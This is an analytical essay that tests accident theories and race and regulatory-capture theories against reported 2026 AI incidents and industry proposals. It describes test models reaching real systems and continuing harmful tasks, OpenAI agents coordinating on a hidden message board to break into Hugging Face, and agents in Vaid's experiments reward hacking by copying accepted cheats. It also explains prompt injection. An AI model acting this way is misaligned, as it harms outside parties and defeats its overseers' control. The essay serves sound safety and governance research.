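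Whether these events support Perrow depends on how one classifies them. They look like component failures if the open connection is the main cause. All four happened in tests built by the same partner. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic says it believes none would have occurred if the tests had been isolated as intended. It was also foreseeable that a model instructed to attack a target might reach real systems if it had a way out. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly describes "a problem in the evaluation supply chain" rather than four separate model failures.

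They are also arguably system accidents, because several small faults had to coincide. The connection was open, the instructions were wrong, nobody had told the models which systems were off limits, and the models' usual safeguards were switched off, as is standard in such tests. In one case the partner had also given a fictional company a name that matched a real website. The false statement about internet access resembles the light at Three Mile Island that misled the operators about the valve.

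The resemblance to Perrow's accidents is easy to find in hindsight, but the coupling was different. Perrow's operators had too little time to understand what was happening. Here the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, and months passed before anyone noticed the earliest incident, so there was plenty of time, but nobody was watching. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand, monitored the tests as they ran and read the records more thoroughly. High reliability theory, which stresses vigilance, explains this at least as well as Perrow's theory does. Kroll and colleagues' theory fits less well because neither company knew the connection was open, although the general danger of giving such a model internet access was known.

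Maas partly anticipated this. He had cited automated tools for testing computer security as a case in which operators trade safety against performance, and had said accidents were especially likely in cyberspace. But he was discussing AI systems in use and did not predict that a developer's own safety tests would cause the harm.

The remaining possibility is that the models misbehaved. In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. In September, after closer analysis, Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis and concluded that the models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had kept pursuing their task even when this could cause harm.

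A separate case supports the change of view. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the Claude Mythos 5 model had internet access by design, not through a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. Internet access therefore isn't the whole explanation, at least for this model, which was also involved in one of Anthropic's four incidents.

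Comparing those 9 runs in 43 with the 6 runs in 141,006 that made up Anthropic's first three incidents would be misleading. The UK institute had deliberately enabled internet access for its tests of one model. Anthropic's 141,006 runs involved several models, and it describes them only as runs in which a model could have obtained access. Anyone forecasting the rate of such incidents has to specify which runs count.

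Anthropic's categories also differ from Perrow's. The company asked whether the fault lay in its operations or in the model, while Perrow would ask whether the failures interacted in a way that nobody could have foreseen. A misbehaving model could be a faulty component, or one of several failures in a system accident. Perrow listed operators among a system's components, but his theory leaves unclear whether an AI model that chooses its own actions should count as an operator or as equipment.

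So far the main classification has come from Anthropic, which built the models, commissioned the tests and held the records. Its revised diagnosis was less favorable to its models, which is some evidence of good faith. Irregular has been conducting its own investigation, and Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, for a review lasting at least eight weeks. METR can examine records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees who may share confidential information.

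The facts about the open connection were the same in September as in July, but a forecast that "an operational failure will cause an incident" would have looked right on July 30 and doubtful on September 9. Anyone testing a theory on events like these has to specify in advance what kind of accident it predicts, who will judge the forecast, and on what date.

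## Normalization of deviance and the forecast of a "Challenger disaster" in AI

Engineers knew about the fault for more than four years before it destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had too little time to work out what was wrong. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, introduced the term "normalization of deviance" for the way a warning sign gradually comes to seem acceptable when no disaster follows. In January 2026 the software developer Simon Willison used the idea to forecast a "Challenger disaster" in AI within a year. Six months later, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, but it is hard to say whether the forecast came true.

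### How a damaged seal became normal

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Under the original design, gas should never have damaged the rings, but after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one of them.

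Engineers measured the damage, ran tests, and concluded that a ring could lose more material than it had and still seal. Managers recorded the risk as acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. Vaughan found that the same sequence repeated over the following years: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgment, a review, an official decision to accept the risk, and another launch. Each safe return became evidence at the next review. In 1985 gas got past one ring and damaged its backup as well. Managers imposed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it flight by flight, as NASA's rules allowed.

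On the evening before Challenger's last launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their data, and the manufacturer's own managers withdrew the advice. Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed the rules and believed the joint was safe enough, because years of small, documented decisions had loosened the standard. She was disputing a common conclusion that they had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. Conduct that is deviant in her sense looks that way to outsiders, usually afterward, but not to the people involved. She also described "structural secrecy", in which the divisions and paperwork of a large organization keep information from the people who need it, even though nobody is hiding anything.

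Like the nuclear weapons record, the shuttle's 24 safe flights before the accident were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if the true risk had been 1 in 25 per flight, 24 safe flights in a row would have happened about 38 percent of the time (0.96^24).

Vaughan started from a disaster, so her study can't show how often organizations relax a standard after good experience and turn out to be right. Engineers sometimes learn that a part is tougher than they had assumed, and at the time this may look just like normalization.

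The theory has had one fairly good test on a later case. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up during re-entry because foam insulation had struck its wing at launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and NASA had gradually stopped treating it as a threat to safety. Vaughan's book had come out seven years earlier, so she could not have fitted her theory to *Columbia*. But the case involved the same agency as *Challenger*, she had not forecast the accident, and she helped to write the investigators' report.

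### From shuttles to coding agents

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI agents, in which a language model takes actions such as sending email or running code. His essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, is largely about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file and the model follows them as though its user had written them. According to a summary by Willison (2025), Rehberger argues that companies treat the models' output as reliable, although the models do not consistently follow instructions. In his account, nothing goes wrong most of the time, so companies become less careful or skip human oversight, and then mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

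Past safety is even weaker evidence of future safety for AI software than it was for the shuttle. The shuttle's seals could fail on any cold launch, but criminals may leave a weakness alone until enough people use the software to make an attack profitable.

Willison also uses the idea more broadly than Vaughan did, describing deviance as "ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing their standards". The engineers Vaughan studied followed the protocols, and her main point was that this was not enough. A company that knowingly cuts corners fits Willison's description but not Vaughan's account, so anyone applying the theory to AI has to choose between them before looking for cases.

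Willison made his forecast a month later on a podcast whose guests predict what will happen in one, three and six years. His write-up, *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (Willison, 2026), includes the prediction that "we're due a Challenger disaster with respect to coding agent security". Coding agents write and run programs, often on the user's own computer. Willison said that many people, himself included, give them almost unlimited access, and that each time his computer comes to no harm, he concludes that doing so is fine. The worst case he imagined was a worm, a prompt injection that spreads by adding itself to software packages its victims work on.

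This forecast has a deadline and a mechanism, but no probability and no threshold for what counts as a disaster. Its published versions also differ. *Predictions 2026*, the Oxide and Friends podcast's own list, mentions a "challenger disaster" and Rehberger's essay but not prompt injection. The newsletter edition of Willison's post leaves out the worm.

Another forecast on Willison's list is easier to check. He predicted an outstanding breeding season for the kākāpō, a rare New Zealand parrot, because the rimu trees it depends on were in fruit. He cited researchers who said all 87 females of breeding age might lay. Anyone can look at the trees beforehand and count the eggs afterward. Willison named no comparable sign that people could look for in the months before a coding-agent disaster.

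### What OpenAI staff saw before the attack

In July 2026, AI agents attacked the Hugging Face platform while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, which measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

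Vaughan's theory concerns what the people in charge noticed and how they responded. OpenAI gave its account of both in a technical report in August.

| Date (2026) | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July 5 response still did not know that the board existed |
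| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, repaired and rebuilt it, and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
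| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff stopped the test and on July 20 linked it to Hugging Face |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* put the gap between the first problematic behavior and OpenAI's discovery at a week or more, but the gap was nearly eight weeks counting from the sighting in late May.

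OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot", and the company concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Such an admission is probably reliable, but nearly everything known about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' transcripts, but the company's own investigation was outside their scope.

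### Three readings of one forecast

Whether Willison was right depends on what kind of event he meant.

| Reading | What would count | The July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A prompt-injection attack on people who use coding agents | A miss |
| Middle | Any security disaster caused by coding agents | Arguable |
| Wide | An organization overlooks warning signs before an AI security incident | A hit |

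The narrow reading is closest to what Willison wrote, since he called the forecast his latest version of a prediction about prompt injection. No outside attacker planted instructions in July, and the victim was a company that had not been running the agents. Someone determined to count the forecast as a hit could still point to the message board. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agents took instructions from text they happened to read, which somewhat resembles prompt injection, and the messages spread a little like a worm. But Willison was worried about harm to users. The forecast runs until early January 2027, and scoring it over the whole year would require deciding how large an attack must be to grab headlines.

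On the middle reading, the dispute is mostly over what counts as a "disaster". The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization, and it delayed the training of its frontier models in response. But nobody died, and OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. The loss of *Challenger*, by comparison, grounded the shuttle fleet for more than two and a half years. The agents were also not the kind of coding agents Willison had in mind, because OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for a test.

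The forecast has clearly come true only on the broad reading, which is also the easiest to satisfy, because investigators who search a company's records after an accident will usually find a warning sign that somebody overlooked.

Suppose, for illustration, that a qualifying event on the narrow reading has a 30 percent chance in any year if Rehberger and Willison are right about complacency, and a 10 percent chance if they are wrong. A hit would then have a likelihood ratio of 3. If the chances on the wide reading are 98 and 95 percent, the ratio is 1.03, and a hit is almost no evidence. A judge who can choose the reading afterward would find a hit at least 95 percent of the time, even if the theory is false.

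*OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes the incident at length without mentioning Willison's forecast of a Challenger disaster. On July 31, Willison (2026) noted that the podcast had revisited some of its January predictions, but did not say how this one had fared. He had also predicted in January that 2026 would be the year "we're finally going to solve sandboxing", meaning the secure confinement of untrusted code. The July incident was a failure of that kind of confinement, so if it counts in favor of the Challenger forecast, it should probably also count against the sandboxing forecast.

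### Did OpenAI normalize the warnings?

Even the wide reading leaves Vaughan's theory largely untested, because overlooking a sign is different from normalizing it. In her account, people know about the sign, examine it and come to regard it as acceptable. The events of June 27 fit this account best, because responders knew about the message board and on-call staff still let the test continue. But OpenAI does not explain why the staff did so. They may have seen similar activity end harmlessly before, which would be normalization. Or they may have assumed that any test of hacking skills would set off security alerts, or lacked a rule for agents that talk to each other.

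The leaders who handled the July 5 alert, by contrast, had never heard of the message board, so they could not have grown used to it. Structural secrecy would explain this, as would Hopkins's simpler diagnosis of Three Mile Island, that a warning never reached the people who needed it.

The order of events also fits the theory poorly. If staff had been growing used to the agents' behavior, their responses should have weakened, but they let the test run in June and took the whole service offline in July. The two responses aren't directly comparable, since the July alert followed an outage and was plainly more serious. The decision to resume testing two days later looks more like the shuttle program, where managers also treated a repair or a review as enough reason to continue.

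In Anthropic's four incidents, by contrast, nobody had noticed any warning, so there was nothing to normalize. Similar accidents can evidently happen with or without the process Vaughan described.

### How earlier misses count

After making his forecast, Willison admitted that about twice a year he warns of an imminent prompt injection attack big enough to make headlines, and that each time he has been wrong. A few days earlier, in *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026, today at 4pm PT*, Willison (2026) had said of his predictions from the previous year, "With hindsight I did very badly". Few forecasters volunteer this kind of information, and it makes his record easier to score fairly.

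He gives no count, so suppose that he had made six earlier forecasts, each covering half a year, and that all six failed. A simple method called Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to such a record. The estimated chance of an attack in the next half-year is then 1 in 8, and the chance over a full year is

1 − (7/8 × 8/9) ≈ 0.22.

This is a reasonable baseline for the narrow reading and is much lower than the word "due" suggests. It will be too low if the danger is growing, which is plausible because more people now run agents with wide access to their computers.

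Earlier misses still count against a forecaster whose latest forecast comes true. If Willison had meant a 70 percent chance each time, and the seventh forecast came true after six misses, his average Brier score, where lower is better, would be (6 × 0.49 + 0.09)/7, or about 0.43. Someone who said 15 percent every time would have scored about 0.12.

A defender could reply that Vaughan's theory predicts the misses. Organizations become less careful during long quiet periods, so several years without an attack may be what comes before a disaster. That is a fair reading of Vaughan, but if both quiet years and disasters count as evidence of complacency, every outcome fits the theory. To avoid this, the defender would have to say how quickly the risk should rise and how many quiet years would count against the theory.

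Anyone who broadens the January forecast to include the July incident should also broaden Willison's earlier forecasts, and some of those might then count as correct. Redrawing the boundaries of disruptive innovation raises the same issue.

### The alerts that came to nothing

The June 27 decision looks bad because of what happened next. Judging it fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had dismissed without harm, and the company's account of the incident does not include that number.

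Suppose that staff dismissed 500 such alerts in a year and one of them preceded a break-in. Letting the test continue would have been harmless 99.8 percent of the time. If they had dismissed only five, it would have been harmless 80 percent of the time, and the decision would be much harder to defend. Even a risk of 1 in 500 may be too high if a break-in does more than 500 times as much harm as a needless stop. But people who knowingly accept a small risk haven't necessarily let their standards slip.

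The real number could be large. In an August comment on the incident, Willison supposed that OpenAI had been running thousands of tasks in parallel and said he could see how staff might miss a tiny subset of agents leaving each other messages. He thought this explained the lax monitoring but did not excuse it.

Harmless cases can also strengthen a warning, as the *Challenger* investigation showed. On the evening before the launch, engineers and managers compared the temperatures of earlier flights with O-ring damage. Some had been cold and some warm, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The presidential commission on the accident later added the flights without damage. All four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with only 3 of the 20 warmer ones. Leaving out the undamaged flights had hidden this pattern. A list of dismissed alerts at OpenAI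 that recorded what triggered each one would therefore be more useful than a count.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that could produce such a list. When a serious alert reaches the safety, security and research teams and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If Vaughan is right, staff should pause less often for the same kind of alert as false alarms accumulate. But they would also pause less often if they were simply getting better at recognizing false alarms. To tell the two apart, an outside evaluator could plant realistic test alerts every few months without telling the staff. If staff missed more of these alerts over time, that would suggest normalization rather than improved skill.

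Any AI companies that dismissed similar alerts and never had an accident are also missing, just as uneventful cases were missing from Turchin's list of crises.

### Vaid's experiments on cheating agents

Experiments can supply the comparison cases that company records lack, though so far they involve AI agents, not companies. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments used 20,111 agents based on six frontier models.

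Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that any correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code aimed at particular test inputs. An agent could respond honestly by submitting a correct program that failed, or by stopping to report the problem. It cheated if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer the faulty test expected. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labeled as accepted or rejected by the system.

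| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

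These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and no acceptance labels. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings in the networks, the share that cheated was 12 percent after three rounds. Warnings in a team chat were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82 percent of agents still cheated.

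Before each experiment, Vaid wrote down the design, the main outcome and a range for each predicted result. This is much stricter than anything Willison did. But the protocols are in the project's own repository and will become public only when the article is published, so outsiders cannot yet check them.

### Imitation, permission or normalization

Vaid considers two explanations for the spread. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission to break the rule, or they may copy a teammate's cheat because it works. In the experiments that changed only the label, most agents copied the cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. This suggests that they were imitating working code, since permission alone would not explain copying a rejected cheat. Removing the labels from an accepted record also made little difference. Without them, 74 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 81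 when the labels were present.

The result with the AI reviewer is weaker evidence for imitation than it appears. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats, 59 (34 percent) also cheated. That rate is far above the 7 percent for agents working alone, but almost the same as the 33 percent for agents in teams with an empty record. Without a matching group that saw no cheat, it is hard to tell how much the rejected cheats contributed.

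Imitation can't explain all the cheating either. Among single agents with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading one sentence about how acceptance worked. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and hadn't read that sentence. Permission evidently also matters, and imitation and permission probably reinforce each other.

Neither explanation is normalization in Vaughan's sense. At NASA, a group revised its judgment of a known danger over several years in which the danger caused no accident. Vaid's agents didn't need such a history. For the model used in most of the experiments, one accepted cheat was enough to raise cheating from 44 to 96 percent when agents knew how acceptance worked. The gradual growth of cheating in the networks reflects a cheat reaching new neighbors, and there is no sign that each agent's own standards were slowly falling.

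If deviance is normalized, a lowered standard should also persist after the situation that lowered it. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 percent of the others. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

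A defender of Vaughan could answer that the accepted label corresponds to NASA's official decisions to accept a risk, so the experiments compress the same process. To test this, a researcher could show agents a record of earlier harmless violations, without any code they could copy. If cheating rose with the number of violations in the record, imitation could not explain the increase.

### Why agents cannot stand in for companies

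There is no obvious way to apply these results to a company, because an agent might represent an employee, a department or a whole firm. Vaid's agents were mostly copies of a single model, with no careers to protect and no memory beyond the files available to them. Vaughan's explanation, by contrast, depends on engineers who met repeatedly, developed a shared view of the evidence, and had to justify it in writing to managers under pressure to launch.

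Vaid expected agents to respond to a group's approval much as people do, partly because language models learn from human writing. That gives some reason to think the results might carry over to people, but switching models could take cheating from near-universal to none. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It is therefore unclear which model's behavior should represent people.

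The experiments are more informative about the agents that attacked Hugging Face than about the staff supervising them. Wijk and colleagues report that agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside the scope of their tasks, and that shared messages helped draw them in. Vaid's data contain no evidence about why on-call staff let the test continue on June 27.

Researchers could run a similar comparison on companies, measuring how often firms copy a rival's relaxed safety rule when regulators or customers punish the rival and when they do not. Punishment might well have more effect on companies than rejection had on the agents in Vaid's experiments, because a company that copies a punished rival can expect to lose money, while an agent that copied a rejected cheat had very little to lose.

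## Race and regulatory capture theories: what they expected of AI companies

Vaughan traced the decline in NASA's safety standards to causes inside the agency, whereas in race theory the cause is pressure from competitors. Race theory predicts that AI companies will take fewer precautions than any of them would like, because each is afraid of being overtaken. Regulatory capture theory predicts that companies will shape regulation to suit themselves. In September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for the whole industry to slow down with government help, and two of his main rivals responded favorably. Supporters of either theory could say they had expected this.

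### A model of the race

In a collective action problem, a group would do better if everyone cooperated, but each member does better still by leaving the cooperation to others. The two-player version is called the prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to AI companies. AI may be safer if all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone risks losing to its competitors.

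Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this idea into a mathematical model two years before OpenAI existed. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. The model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ.
- µ is the highest possible capability. When µ is large, skill decides most races. When it is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting precautions.
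- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster.

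Take two teams that do not know anyone's capability, including their own. They choose the same s, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and its AI is now slightly more likely to fail, which costs ε/2. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

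se/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e)

If the formula gives more than 1, both teams choose complete safety. With µ = 1 and e = 1, they choose a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster.

Each team's average payoff is then 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would get 0.50, but either team could raise its payoff to 0.54 by secretly cutting its safety to 0.82, which would leave the other with 0.33. Both teams would therefore gain from an enforced limit that neither would keep to alone.

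### Which results are worth testing

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
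| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely in every column. Almost anyone would have guessed this without a model, so finding it in the AI industry would be only weak evidence for the model, like the rain in April in Meehl's example.

The effect of information is more surprising. People usually assume that openness makes a dangerous industry safer, but in this model the teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is known, a leader with a narrow lead has to cut its precautions to stay in front. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It gives up the chase as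 long as the leader's safety is no higher than

s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, and a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety.

Race theories make two predictions that few other theories make. A leading company should take more precautions as its lead grows, and it should cut them after a published comparison shows that a rival has nearly caught up. A researcher could check the second prediction by recording whether each company spends less time testing its models after such a comparison appears.

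Another odd result is that extra competitors sometimes lower the risk. If teams know only their own capability, with µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. This would be hard to test because nobody knows how to measure µ for a real industry.

Anyone applying the model to AI companies has to decide what its terms stand for. For example, s could be testing time, the share of staff working on safety, or the strength of a company's security. The model also has a single finish line, whereas real companies release one product after another, and its teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, which no AI company does.

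### Shorter tests and longer delays

The most obvious way to check race theory is to look at how long companies spend on safety testing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's process, that the company had begun giving some testers only days to assess new models for safety. Testers had about six months to assess GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Race theory predicts shorter testing like this. It also predicts the clauses in some safety policies that let a company loosen its safeguards if a competitor has gone ahead without them.

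OpenAI instead attributed the shorter testing times to automated tests, which it said had made the process more efficient. That may well be part of the reason, and the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing took place. If competition is the cause, tests should be shortest when a rival is about to release something, while automation should shorten them in quiet months too. The report covers only a few models from one company, which is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

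The best-known events of 2026 went against the 2013 model, which gives no reason to expect a team to slow down, since doing so only makes it more likely to lose. OpenAI paused some model training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It was still holding back some work in August, when Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the company had delayed the release of its Astra model while it re-evaluated its safety practices.

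A defender of the race theory could reasonably reply that OpenAI learned from the incident that its precautions provided less safety than it had thought, so it needed more of them. But that reply would explain any pause after any accident. A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI had damage to repair. The agents had broken into its own systems too and could read 956 stored secrets, and Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company. Most companies would pause in that position, with or without a race. The delay was also short, since Anthropic was comparing its models with GPT-6 Astra by early November.

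Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as a repair. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The simple version of race theory rules out this kind of voluntary slowdown.

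The full model allows it, however, if Anthropic was far enough ahead. Karpf (2026) had observed in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical essay about Amodei, that Anthropic was winning the race. An earlier case fits less well, because Anthropic was then a young company with no established lead. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that the company had held back its first Claude model for about six months, at some commercial cost. But this is his own account, and a company may have several reasons for not releasing its first product.

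Amodei offers a rival theory, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can lead companies to take more precautions as well as fewer. The theory predicts that rivals will copy such practices without a law requiring it. This prediction will be difficult to test for the practice he has promoted most, giving outside evaluators employee-like access, because a White House agreement with the industry has since recommended similar steps, and a rival that adopts the practice now may be responding to the government.

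### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that industries generally acquire regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. For example, licensing rules about who may practice a trade also protect the people already in it. Stigler listed favors an industry might want from the state, including subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitutes for its products, and help fixing prices.

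Later definitions are broader. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes one by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó that covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does, "in any of its forms". That definition counts all successful lobbying as capture. The article says AI is especially exposed to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know they lack expertise go to those companies for it. Capture does not require bribery, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also points out. That paper adds that professions threatened by AI, such as law, medicine and teaching, have their own reasons to influence a regulator.

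Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and two colleagues applied regulatory capture theory to AI in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), based on interviews with 17 policy experts. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials work on, as a way the industry gets what it wants. The experts worried mostly that capture would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others.

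That is nearly the opposite of a licensing law that keeps competitors out. Both are possible, and a company might want weak rules on one subject and strict rules on another. But if strict rules, weak rules and no rules can all be signs of capture, a critic can find capture in almost any policy. The theory can be tested only if someone specifies which company gains from a rule and at whose expense.

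### One request with two explanations

On July 28, 2026, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. A day later, Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures from workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta, and by August 2 Willison (2026) counted 1,324. Axios reported that the signatories acknowledged no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

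Race theory would predict this, but the model's players are teams, and the signatories were individuals who may want a slowdown that their employers do not. OpenAI's position provides some evidence at the company level. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped with the letter's wording, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a company statement that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". However, a company gives up very little by making a promise about the future.

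Amodei went further in September, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was to give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. The second was common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, though he wrote that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, responded favorably, according to Karpf.

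The split between the steps matches the payoffs in the two-team model, in which each team wants a limit only if it binds the other. Armstrong and colleagues had suggested that teams could escape the race by making agreements, but they did not forecast that companies would ask for one. Nobody seems to have publicly drawn that prediction from the model before 2026.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, saw the same conduct as self-interest. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September he told the companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. He preferred holding them liable for harm to a system of government approval. When Amodei published a more detailed plan on November 30, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

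The capture reading has good precedents. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the US Food and Drug Administration, and competitors complained that the law's limits on advertising would protect the leading brand. Support from both Altman and Musk is also consistent with capture, because established companies can all benefit from rules that keep others out. Leading companies are about as likely to call for regulation under race theory as under capture theory.

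### Predictions that separate the theories

The details of a proposal are more informative than the fact that a company made one.

| Feature of the proposal | If companies want to escape a race | If companies want rules that favor them |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | Heaviest for the proposer and its closest rivals | Heaviest for smaller rivals and newcomers |
| Enforcement | Strict, since one defector can restart the race | Weak wherever it would affect the proposer |
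| Evaluators | Independent of the companies they test | Dependent on those companies |
| If the proposer falls behind | It still wants the limit | It loses interest or asks for an exemption |

Anthropic produced two texts in the autumn of 2026 that a researcher could score in this way. The first was a confidential draft bill that Politico published on October 16. The company told reporters that the bill represented proposals it had been advocating since June. The second was Amodei's November plan.

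| Term | October draft bill | November plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Evaluators who can certify themselves, and whom the companies may pay | Government agencies or organizations they license |
| When the government can block a model | After persuading a federal court of an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | When the model poses an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined administrative process |
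| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden | Free to go further in most areas |

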